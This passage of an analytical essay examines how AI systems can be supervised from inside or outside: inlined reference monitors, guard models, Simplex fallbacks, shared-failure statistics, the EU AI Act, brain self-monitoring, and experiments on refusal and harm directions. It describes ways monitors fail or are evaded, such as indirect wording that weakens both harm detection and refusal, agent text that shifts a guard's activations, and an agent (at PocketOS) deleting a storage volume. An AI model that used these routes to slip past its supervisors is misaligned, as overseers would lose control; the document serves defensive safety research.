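A reference monitor can be built into the program it monitors. An inlined reference monitor consists of security checks that a tool inserts into an untrusted program's code before the program runs. For example, the tool might put a check before every instruction that opens a network connection, so that the connection fails if the program has already read a confidential file. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, credit Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider with pioneering this method. Erlingsson and Schneider (2000), in *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection*, used it to enforce Java's own access-control policy in two ways, one of which performed competitively.

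The inserted checks share the program's memory and run as part of it, but the program cannot remove them. The rewriting tool determines where they go, and the program cannot change its own instructions afterwards. Java's rules also prevent the program from jumping past a check or overwriting the variables that hold the monitor's records. The monitor is therefore both internal and functionally isolated.

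Vanoverberghe and Piessens call it "non-trivial" to ensure that the monitor intercepts every relevant event in an object-oriented language, where a program can reach the same operation by many routes. The recipient of a program may also not trust whoever inserted the monitor's checks into it. In *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (2010), the developer inserts the checks and supplies a proof that they enforce the policy, and the recipient's device can verify that proof.

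An internal supervisor can be isolated as long as something outside the supervised program keeps the checks in place. In Java, the rewriting tool and the software that runs the program do this.

### Which requirements learned weights can meet

A mechanism that exists only in a model's weights, such as trained refusal, partly meets the requirement to be always invoked. A model like Llama-3.1-8B uses all its weights for every token, so it cannot skip the arithmetic that implements refusal. But that arithmetic runs only while the model is generating text. If an agent writes and starts a script, the script can delete a thousand files without the network computing anything, so the mechanism has to act before the script runs.

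Making the mechanism tamper-proof is harder. A prompt cannot change the stored weights, and neither can an agent that has no access to the weight files or to the software that runs the model. However, the mechanism operates on activations, which depend on the prompt. A neural network also lacks the barrier that stops a Java program from writing to its monitor's variables, so any layer can change the numbers that a later layer uses to detect danger. An unusual prompt may therefore keep the mechanism idle without changing any weights. Further training can also weaken it.

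Learned weights do worst on verification. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that learned parameters are sometimes too complex to understand, analyse and verify, and that this is often true of neural networks. It adds that explaining a network's middle layers is not enough to show that the network behaves safely, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate that explanation.

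A simple activation probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs only 4,096 weights and a threshold, far fewer numbers than GCOS III had instructions, so anyone can check its arithmetic. But whether a high score indicates danger depends on the eight billion weights that produce the activations, and nobody can check those weights.

A guard model has the same problem, since it too consists of learned weights. But ordinary software can block every tool call until the guard has evaluated it, and can prevent the agent from accessing the guard's weights. Separation can therefore make a learned supervisor tamper-proof and ensure that it is always invoked, but cannot make it verifiable. The tamper-proofing is incomplete if the guard reads text that the agent writes, because that text can change the guard's activations. Li and colleagues found a model-based permission monitor that received such text.

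### An unverified controller with a verified fallback

If nobody can verify a learned component, engineers can still try to build a system whose safety does not depend on it. Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha published in 2001. It combines two controllers so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, describes a complex controller that performs better, a simple fallback that is highly reliable, and a safety check that switches between them. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for checking safety while the system runs.

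Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback does nothing except brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds must allow for the 2 m the car travels between checks, so it has to switch to the fallback when the gap is down to 42 m. This assumes that the car cannot speed up between checks. If the network could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² in that time, the car would reach 20.3 m/s and the threshold would be about 43.2 m.

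The monitor needs the speed, the gap and the deceleration, but no information about how the network chooses its actions. The guarantee holds even if the network is badly trained or an attacker has manipulated it, but it depends on the assumed deceleration being correct. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 m to stop, so a threshold of 42 m is far too short.

Later work relaxes some of Simplex's restrictions. In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control after taking over, whereas *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) can return control to a neural network. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback in advance and relies on run-time checks instead. According to its project page, the University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* adds isolation by running normal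 and secure control software in separate environments on one processor. Simplex already separates authority, and isolation also prevents the complex controller from interfering with the switch.

A fallback can also be worse than the controller it replaces. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a human driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road takes over from an automated car because they don't understand why it is driving so carefully. If simple limits are too strict, the learned controller ends up imitating the limiter and is no longer worth having.

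### Where "safe" has no formula

A car approaches an obstacle gradually, across a gap that can be measured in metres, but a coding agent can go from harmless work to an irreversible loss in one command. No instrument measures how close the agent is to causing such a loss. The criterion for refusing an action is also unclear. As *Kairos* (2026) explains, whether an action is authorised often depends on intent that a monitor "cannot specify in advance". A monitor that must allow or refuse each action immediately will therefore either refuse some legitimate work or allow some attacks.

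The agent also lacks an equivalent of brakes. A stationary car is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. *Kairos* addresses this by holding the effects of actions in a staging area until a later check, which lets the monitor enforce more kinds of rule than if it had to decide immediately. Tether's disposable file layer serves a similar purpose. Both work somewhat like brakes, but only for effects that software can hold back. Once a storage provider has carried out a deletion, discarding the agent's local changes does not restore the volume.

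Engineers can instead choose a narrower criterion that has a formula. For example, a gate could allow a volume to be deleted only if a backup less than an hour old exists under different credentials. This gate would probably have blocked the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume, as long as the agent could not bypass it. It would also block some harmless deletions, and it would not prevent data leaks or faulty code. Such rules can protect against the losses their designers thought of, while the stopping-distance rule covers every collision with a stationary obstacle ahead.

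### Failures with a shared cause

The car's monitor is useless if it gets the distance from the same faulty camera as the neural network. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the errors a model shares with its supervisor are an example. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause into a root cause, here the camera fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes both components to it. Their examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures and environment. For a guard model, one could add having the same training data as the model it supervises and reading the same misleading text.

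K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used model of such failures in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If λ is the component's failure rate, the model splits it into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The same split works for probabilities. If each of two safety layers misses 1% of dangerous cases and the misses are independent, both layers miss the same case 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each layer's misses instead have a shared cause (β = 0.1), that cause makes both layers miss 0.1% of cases, and the remaining independent misses coincide in 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of cases. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the rate under independence.

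Adding a third layer of the same kind reduces this figure only to about 0.10%, because in this model a shared cause defeats every layer at once. If the layers were independent, the third would cut the rate from 0.01% to 0.0001%. When shared causes account for most failures, making the layers different helps more than adding layers.

β is hard to determine. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that makes decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the decisions. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary.

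There is no reason to expect language models to fall within these ranges. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the method to software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, and note that most models of shared failures rely on operational data. Two copies of a program with the same bug will fail on the same input, which puts β near 1 for that kind of failure. An agent and a guard built on the same language model perform different tasks, so their β should be lower, but finding out how much lower requires measuring how often monitors miss the same cases.

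A fixed β also understates the risk from an attacker. The calculation assumes that inputs arrive at some natural rate, but an attacker can search for the rare input that defeats both layers and then use it repeatedly.

### What standards say about independence

According to Rausand and Lundteigen, functional safety standards in all sectors now require engineers to account for common-cause failures. For AI, the Bureau of Indian Standards text allows a monitor to use either conventional technology or AI. If the monitor uses AI, the developer must consider its independence from the monitored system when justifying the design, but the text sets no minimum level of independence.

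The text suggests ways to increase independence, mostly through training and evidence. Different teams can build the components, with different training data, labelling rules and sensors. The text also lists different hardware, which would help little if two models misunderstood the same instruction. Developers who rely on redundant networks should test them for common-cause failures. In some designs, the text permits a monitor to share evidence with a network by using its internal activations, but it warns that networks can be confidently wrong.

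The text sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, and additional methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III. But the text applies existing risk-reduction concepts to technology of any class if "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", for example in a sandbox, prevents it from affecting a safety function. Isolation can thus replace verification of the learned component, but only if the component cannot affect safety.

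ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The scope of the second part, as given in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, includes using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe, as the brakes do in the car example.

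### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not prescribe where the oversight measures must be located. Under *Article 14*, the provider can build them into the system before selling it, when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. In each case, people must be able to monitor the system, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, so a mechanism inside the model can support these people but not replace them.

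The Act comes closest to functional isolation in its preamble. Under *Recital 73*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". An inlined reference monitor would fit this description well, but trained refusal fits it poorly because the system's own processing can keep the refusal from activating.

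Article 14 requires redundancy only for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people may still make the same error, since they may see the same misleading image.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August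 2030. An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk, so even after these dates Article 14 would not require its provider to build in a stop button.

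## Self-monitoring and inhibition in people and animals

People notice many of their own mistakes before anyone points them out, and they can cancel a movement they have begun. In both cases, the brain oversees its own activity. Brains are therefore a working example of internal supervision, and some researchers have based proposals for safe AI on how they think this supervision works.

### Learning and steering

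Steve Byrnes makes one such proposal in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026), which divides the brain into two parts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, follows rules set by the genes, such as getting goosebumps in the cold. It also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, even though their learning algorithms are broadly similar.

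The two parts process sensory input separately. A mouse runs away from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. Its visual cortex may learn to recognise these shapes, but genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, so they cannot wire those neurons to an escape circuit. The steering subsystem has its own visual area, the superior colliculus, which needs no such learning. Byrnes would deliberately copy this duplication in an AGI, although some writers regard it as clumsy design.

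In AI terms, the steering subsystem has its own weights and evidence, and evolution rather than experience set its rules. It has some direct authority, since it can make the mouse run without involving the learning subsystem. Otherwise it works mostly by training the learning subsystem, which is therefore under constant training pressure.

The designers of a brain-like AI would write its steering subsystem, so they would decide what the AI finds rewarding. Byrnes does not expect intelligence to produce good motives, citing high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Designers could try to give the AI a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but according to Byrnes nobody knows how.

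A simple steering subsystem cannot refer to concepts that the learner has acquired. A fixed circuit can detect sugar on the tongue but not debt, popularity or the loss of a customer's data, because the learning subsystem forms these concepts during its lifetime and the designers cannot know beforehand where it will store them. As with Minsky's B-brain, a subsystem simple enough to check by hand is probably too simple to respond directly to most of what people care about.

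An essay in Asterisk explains Byrnes's answer, a set of learned circuits called thought assessors. Each one receives signals from the rest of the learning subsystem and learns to predict one output of the steering subsystem. Suppose someone makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. The steering subsystem has no representation of "scientist" or "admiration", but a thought assessor can learn which patterns of thought tend to precede an innate response, and so connect that response to the learned concepts.

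A thought assessor resembles an activation probe, since both read a network's internal state and learn to predict a label from outside the network. Both can also learn the wrong pattern, and if an assessor does, the steering subsystem may have no independent evidence that would reveal the mistake. Thought assessors therefore give the steering subsystem access to richer concepts but make it less independent. The essay describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details" and adds that the theory has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

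A looser version of the idea applies to agents built from language models, where the steering part is whatever sets the agent's goals and breaks them into smaller ones. Developers could write the top-level goal in ordinary language, such as "accept correction from people", and concentrate their safety work on the steering part. They would not need to locate learned concepts, because the language model already interprets words such as "correction". But like the PocketOS agent's written instructions, such a goal takes effect only through the weights it is supposed to steer.

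### Judging one's own choice wrong

Rewards can teach a system what to aim for, but they do not explain how it can make a choice and then judge that choice wrong a moment later. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) propose that people evaluate their own decisions with the same calculation they would use for someone else's.

Suppose a person has to say whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. Let *d* be 1 if they are moving right and −1 if left. The person's brain receives a sample of the motion, called the decision variable, *X*act, which equals *d* plus random noise with standard deviation σact. The person answers "right" if *X*act is above zero and "left" otherwise.

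A second noisy sample, the confidence variable *X*conf, is used for evaluating that answer. Its noise has a standard deviation of σconf, and the noise in the two samples has a correlation of ρ. Confidence, *z*, is the probability that the answer *a* is correct, given the confidence variable and the answer itself:

*z* = P(*a* = *d* | *X*conf, *a*)

In the simplest version of the model, the two variables are the same, so the system can be unsure about a choice but can never judge it wrong. Suppose the dots are moving right, but noise brings the sample down to −0.2, so the person answers "left". If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, "left" is about 60% likely to be correct given that sample, and this is the person's confidence. A sample closer to zero would bring confidence closer to 50% but never below it, because any sample that favoured "right" would have produced the answer "right".

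Confidence can fall below 50% only if the two variables differ. We can then think of a decider, which uses *X*act, and a checker, which uses *X*conf. The checker combines its own sample with the information that the decider gave a particular answer. If the decider answered "left", the odds that "right" is correct are the product of two ratios:

[P(*X*conf | right) / P(*X*conf | left)] × [P("left" | *X*conf, right) / P("left" | *X*conf, left)]

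Suppose both samples have independent noise of 1. The decider is then right 84% of the time, so its answer alone makes "left" 5.3 times as likely as "right". If the checker's sample is 0.5, it favours "right" by 2.7 to 1. That doesn't outweigh the decider's answer, so the checker is still 66% confident in "left", although it would have answered "right" on its own. If the checker's sample is 1.2, it favours "right" by 11 to 1, and confidence in "left" drops to 32%, so the checker judges the choice wrong.

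### How many errors a checker catches

The table gives a worked example calculated from Fleming and Daw's equations, not results they report. The decider has a noise of 1 throughout, so it gets about 841 of every 1,000 choices right and 159 wrong. The checker catches an error when its confidence in the decider's answer falls below 50%.

| Checker | Errors caught | Correct choices flagged | Number per 1,000 choices |
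|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise, independent | 57% | 3% | 90 errors caught, 28 false alarms |
| Equal noise, correlation 0.8 | 19% | 2% | 31 errors caught, 20 false alarms |
| Equal noise, correlation 1 | 0% | 0% | None of either |
| Half the noise, independent | 94% | 1% | 150 errors caught, 7 false alarms |
| The decider itself, after a second equally good sample | 67% | 3% | 107 errors caught, 27 false alarms |

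The checkers in the first three rows are equally accurate on their own and differ only in how closely their noise matches the decider's. Two good samples will usually agree because both reflect the truth, but ρ measures only their tendency to err in the same direction. It plays a similar role to β for common-cause failures. A model and supervisor that share errors would have a high ρ.

If a regulator reversed every choice that the checker flagged, the independent checker would raise accuracy from 84% to 90%. At a correlation of 0.8, accuracy would reach only 85%, which may not justify adding a second system.

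A checker also needs an accurate estimate of how independent it is of the decider. An independent checker should treat the decider's answer as a second opinion and overrule it only on strong evidence. If their noise is correlated, the decider's answer adds less to the checker's own sample, so weaker evidence should be enough to overrule it. A checker that assumes independence when the correlation is 0.8 requires too much evidence and catches only about 6% of errors. Fleming and Daw show more generally that mistaken beliefs about the noise and its correlation lead to systematic overconfidence or underconfidence.

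The checker with half the noise would be right about 98% of the time if it made the choices itself. In practice, though, a checker may have better information only about the question it has to judge, and so may be unable to replace the decider. For example, the volume look-up suggested for PocketOS could not have fixed the credential error, but it would have been an excellent checker for the deletion.

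The example is mainly relevant to separate evidence. Fleming and Daw deliberately leave open in their equations whether the two variables belong to different brain regions, different people or the same region at different times. They also consider only two-option choices with bell-shaped noise.

Fleming and Daw also discuss an earlier model of confidence in memory that makes a different prediction about correlation. In that model, a higher correlation improves self-evaluation because confidence then follows performance more closely. They propose that experiments should decide between the two predictions. The predictions seem to differ because Fleming and Daw's checker computes confidence by inferring the probability that the choice was right, while the memory model compares a sample with fixed thresholds.

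One experiment does support Fleming and Daw's claim that people use their own choices as evidence. Participants judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. Those who rated their confidence after deciding were better at distinguishing their correct answers from their errors than those who rated it before. Fleming and Daw had simulated this effect before they learned of the data. Their model also predicted lower overall confidence after a decision, but that difference was not statistically significant.

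### The same system a moment later

The last row of the table describes a system that checks its answer later by adding a second sample to the first and judging the answer by the total. Without the second sample, the decision and confidence variables would be identical and the system would catch no errors.

Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 28 people to look for such a process. Participants saw colour words in coloured type and had to press a button quickly unless the word matched its colour or repeated the previous word. When they pressed by mistake, they were to report the error with a second button, and they did so for 68% of their errors.

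During ordinary choices, a signal over the back of the head rose until it reached a fixed level, and the participant then responded. After an error that the participant later reported, the same signal kept rising and reached a fixed level again just before the report. It rose faster when the report came sooner. After correct responses and unreported errors, it died away.

People typically reported their errors more than half a second after the word disappeared, so new visual input could not explain the continued rise. Murphy and colleagues found that activity over the middle of the frontal cortex predicted whether and when people would report an error, and conclude that this region feeds into the later judgement. A single process may therefore both make a decision and check it, with another region supplying some of the additional evidence. But scalp recordings locate activity only roughly,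 and correlation in time does not prove that one region drives another.

People also made the errors they missed more slowly, typically in 543 milliseconds, compared with 457 for the errors they caught. One possible explanation is that fast errors were often slips that conflicted with evidence the brain was still processing, while slow errors more often came from misreading the word, which would also distort the later check. Murphy and colleagues did not test this explanation.

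Brain injuries provide some evidence that acting and judging one's actions are partly separate. Fleming and Daw cite patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex who performed a visual task normally, but whose confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. They also cite an experiment in which researchers temporarily inactivated part of the thalamus in monkeys. The monkeys opted out of more trials, as if they had lost confidence, although their decisions were as accurate as before. These cases suggest that a monitor can fail while the system it monitors still works. They do not show how independent the monitor's errors are from the system's when both are healthy.

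### Is there a dedicated brake?

A monitor also needs a regulator that can act on its output. Neuroscientists use the stop-signal task to study how the brain regulates movement. Participants respond to a stimulus as quickly as they can, but on some trials a second signal, such as a tone, means they should cancel the response they have started to prepare. Experimenters adjust the task so that participants manage to stop on about half of these trials. In the related go/no-go task, participants respond to most stimuli but hold back for others.

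Adam Aron and colleagues attribute stopping an action mainly to a module in the right frontal lobe, whose key component is the right inferior frontal gyrus. In their account, this region and a nearby motor area send a stop command through the subthalamic nucleus, deep in the brain, to suppress output from the motor cortex. The circuit would be a biological example of conditional regulation.

Adam Hampshire and colleagues argue that no part of the brain is specialised for stopping. Zhang, Geng and Lee (2017) summarise this position in *Large-scale functional neural network correlates of response inhibition*. In this account, stopping is one of many control processes that the same frontal and parietal networks support. These networks adjust the competition that happens between neighbouring groups of neurons throughout the cortex.

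Aron's side can cite brain imaging, which finds activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus when people cancel a response, and patients with damage there, who have trouble holding back. However, a stop signal is also a rare event that people have to notice. *Inhibitory Control Development* (Kang, Pineda Hernández and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with control conditions in which participants did not have to stop anything. The networks active during stopping also responded to rare stimuli and to learning a new task. Some of the activity researchers had attributed to a regulator may therefore come from a monitor, or from attention in general.

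The lesion evidence is also mixed. *Hierarchical Organization of Bilateral Prefrontal‐Basal Ganglia Circuits for Response Inhibition Control* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus impaired stopping, and others in which the left hemisphere compensated for damage on the right. Kang and colleagues add that people with Parkinson's disease had similar difficulty stopping whether their symptoms were mainly on the right or left side of the body. These findings count against a module that exists only on the right, although a module could still have parts on both sides.

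Zhang, Geng and Lee combined 225 imaging studies of stopping and related tasks. The three largest clusters of activity were all in the right hemisphere, which fits Aron's account. But only 36% of the activated area was in the frontoparietal network. Most of the rest was in two attention networks and the default mode network, which researchers usually associate with rest and inward thought. Pooling more studies makes it clearer which regions are active, but not which of them the task requires.

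In their own imaging study of 20 people, Lin and colleagues obtained results that fall between the two accounts. Participants pressed a button for real Chinese words and held back for invented ones. Holding back activated the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides. In sessions where people responded faster, the right side became more strongly coupled with deeper regions involved in stopping, but the left side did not. Lin and colleagues infer a hierarchy in which right frontal regions dominate and the left side assists. The sample is small, and coupling between regions does not show which one controls the other.

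Kang and colleagues conclude from studies of children and teenagers that researchers should dismiss the modular account altogether. In one of these studies, children aged 8 to 12 who were good at holding back responses relied on regions towards the back of the brain and did not show the right frontal activity seen in adults. This does not rule out a module in adults, because the module could mature later. The evidence as a whole fits a circuit of several regions, weighted towards the right side of the brain. Aron's revised account already includes several regions, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether that circuit is specialised for stopping.

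### The little man in the head

There is also an old philosophical objection to the idea of a central controller. If a person acts sensibly because a controller in their head decides what to do, the controller's own ability to decide sensibly still needs explaining. Philosophers call this controller a homunculus, or little man. The objection resembles the regress of supervisors, but it concerns explanation rather than reliability. Adding a second supervisor may make a system safer even if it doesn't help explain how either supervisor reaches its judgements.

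The usual reply is to give the controller a much simpler job than the system it controls. Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex*, quote an influential theory of this kind, in which the prefrontal cortex maintains patterns of activity that represent goals and sends signals that favour some pathways elsewhere in the brain over others. For example, a person asked to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green must favour colour over reading. The prefrontal cortex can send the signal that favours colour without being able to read or recognise colours itself.

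This leaves open how the controller selects the right goal, which may require as much intelligence as the rest of the task. Hampshire's account avoids putting that intelligence in one place, but it still has to explain how a whole network settles on one goal. The same problem arises for an AI gate that must tell wanted deletions from unwanted ones.

### Rats without a central controller

Park and colleagues tested whether a central controller is necessary by destroying the medial prefrontal cortex in rats. They placed each rat on a slowly rotating platform and gave it a mild shock whenever it entered one sector of the room. The sector stayed still while the platform turned, so the rat had to rely on landmarks in the room and ignore cues that moved with the floor. If selecting the right cues required the medial prefrontal cortex, the injured rats should have failed.

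The ten injured rats learned to avoid the sector as well as eight rats given sham surgery did, and remembered it equally well a day later. In three more injured rats and three controls, Park and colleagues recorded neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. In both groups, the neurons tended to represent the rat's position in the room when it was near the shock sector and its position on the platform when it was far away. The switching that the task requires therefore continued without the supposed controller.

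The injured rats had trouble only after the researchers moved the shock to the opposite side. They learned the new location as well as the control rats on the first day, but did worse at the start of the second. All eight control rats made fewer mistakes at the start of the second day than at the start of the first, compared with six of the ten injured rats. Park and colleagues suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex helps a rat choose between its old and new memories of where the shock is.

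They conclude that other brain circuits can carry out the control needed for their own tasks. If the task really requires control, which they acknowledge some readers will doubt, this is strong evidence that not all such control depends on the medial prefrontal cortex. The injured brains also had at least a week to reorganise, although an earlier study that temporarily inactivated the region found no impairment either. A rat's prefrontal cortex is also much less elaborate than a person's.

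### Macaques and a rule that changes

Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, studied how four macaques respond to changing rules. The animals chose between two options, one of which was usually more likely to bring a reward, and occasionally the better option became the worse one. An animal may persist with the old choice because it fails to inhibit it or because it has not worked out that the rule has changed. Researchers long regarded such reversal tasks as tests of inhibition, but a failure of the monitor, which detects the change, can look like a failure of the regulator, which stops the old choice.

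To separate the two, Marche and colleagues compared this reversal task with one in which the two options changed value independently. After two unrewarded choices in a row, the macaques switched 73% of the time in the reversal task and 53% of the time in the comparison task. They were apparently estimating whether a reversal had occurred, not just reacting to missing rewards.

Brain imaging linked this estimate to the upper middle part of the frontal cortex and to the hippocampus. The frontal activity was strongest around the time of the choice, while the hippocampus also responded after the outcome, when the macaque could update its estimate. Part of the thalamus was the third region in the circuit. When the researchers temporarily disrupted any of the three regions with ultrasound, the macaques stopped relying on the estimate of a reversal and explored the options based on how uncertain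 they were about each one.

Spreading control across several brain regions does not guarantee redundancy. Park's rats could still do the original task after losing a whole region, but Marche's macaques did worse when any one of three regions was temporarily disturbed. A distributed supervisor tolerates damage only if its parts can substitute for one another, which parts with different jobs may be unable to do.

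The history of the task also shows that lesion studies can mislead. Researchers once attributed reversal learning to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. But Marche and colleagues note that damage to this region does not impair macaques' performance if it spares the nerve fibres underneath. The earlier lesions may have disconnected other regions whose fibres pass nearby.

### From brains to trained networks

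The reasons for a design in the brain may not apply to a trained network. Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem needs its own senses because genes cannot specify where the cortex will store a concept. AI developers, by contrast, can wait until a network has finished learning, record its activations on labelled examples, and train a probe to find the concept. Even if they can read the network's activations, they may still want a supervisor with its own evidence, because the network could be mistaken about the world.

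Brains and language models also differ in what makes two samples independent. In a brain, two samples of the same scene can have different noise because neural activity varies and because evidence keeps arriving or fades. A language model with fixed weights computes essentially the same activations if it processes the same text twice. A second pass can correct the first only if something changes, such as the question, the evidence, the amount of computation or the random selection of tokens. The percentages in the worked example therefore cannot predict how well a language model will check itself. As with β, someone would have to measure the correlation first.

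None of these experiments involved an opponent. The rats and macaques had no incentive to defeat their control systems, and nobody was searching for stimuli that would keep those systems idle. An AI model may face attackers who search for inputs that keep its supervisor idle, or training pressure may lead it to avoid the supervisor's verdicts. Brain studies therefore have little bearing on functional isolation, or on whether a supervisor's authority would survive deliberate attempts to get around it.

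Trained networks are easier to experiment on than brains. A neuroscientist who damages a region may also cut passing fibres, and the animal may recover because its brain reorganises. A researcher working on a neural network can switch off an exact set of weights or activations, rerun the same input, and then restore the network perfectly. Researchers can therefore test directly whether a network's refusals depend on a dedicated mechanism or on processing spread across many layers, rather than relying on an analogy with the brain.

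## Experiments with a regulator inside the network

Trained refusal is the most familiar regulator inside a network. It has to detect harmful requests and decline them. Researchers can test whether detection and refusal are separate functions by adding a chosen pattern to the network's activations and observing what changes.

### Detecting harm and refusing

A chat model's input ends with a few fixed tokens that follow the user's instruction and mark the start of the model's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last of these fixed tokens. They focused on harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last fixed token, they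 resembled those for other answered requests. The activations seem to reflect the kind of request at the earlier position and what the model is about to do at the later one.

The harm direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, taken at the later position. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. Adding either one to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it.

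To distinguish the harm direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a harmless request, such as making a cake, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", and it normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. The researchers conclude that only the harm direction changes the model's judgement of the request.

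The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A pattern that merely triggered refusals would not produce "Certainly". But "No" is a refusal-like word. In the slides, the refusal direction also produces "No" for a harmful request, where the correct answer is "Certainly", so it may produce "No" whatever the model's judgement. In a LessWrong post also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers tell a reader who raised a similar point that the direction may work shallowly, by prompting words of refusal.

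Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the separation between detecting harm and acting on it in 15 models, using requests that one model refused and another answered. On these requests, a harm score should match each model's decision if it reflects that model's own plan, but it cannot match both decisions if it reflects only the request. Their measure of this match is 0 for a score that all models share and about 0.45 for a model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal. For the harm score, the measure was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. This supports the claim that detecting and acting are distinct functions, although both use the same weights.

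Detection and refusal can be distinct functions without being independent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions that differed only in how openly they stated the same intent. In eight attempts per version, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. For the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, the internal harm signal also dropped, by 3.8 times its standard deviation on harmless prompts. The softer wording weakened both detection and refusal, so the two functions shared errors within one network. Most of the answers were harmful when judged against the original request.

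### Steering only when a condition holds

Developers can also add a regulator to a finished model without changing its weights, by using the refusal direction as a steering vector. On its own this makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a check that decides whether to steer:

**h**′ = **h** + *f*(sim(**h**, proj**c** **h**)) · α · **v**

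Here **h** is the activation, **c** the condition vector, **v** the behaviour vector and α the strength of the change. The projection, proj**c** **h**, is the part of **h** that lies along **c**. The software computes the cosine similarity between **h** and this projection, and *f* is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, the condition vector is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.8. For the activation (3, 1), the projection is (3, 0), and the similarity is

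(3 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (√10 × 3) = 0.95

The activation (3, 1) passes the threshold. If the behaviour vector is (0, 1) and α is 2, the software adds (0, 2) and the activation becomes (3, 3). For the activation (1, 3), the projection is (1, 0) and the similarity is 0.32, which is below the threshold, so the software leaves the activation unchanged.

The score depends on an activation's direction but not its size, so (0.3, 0.1) also scores 0.95. Sign doesn't affect it either, because (−3, 1) projects to (−3, 0) and again scores 0.95. Distinguishing an activation from its opposite requires a different score.

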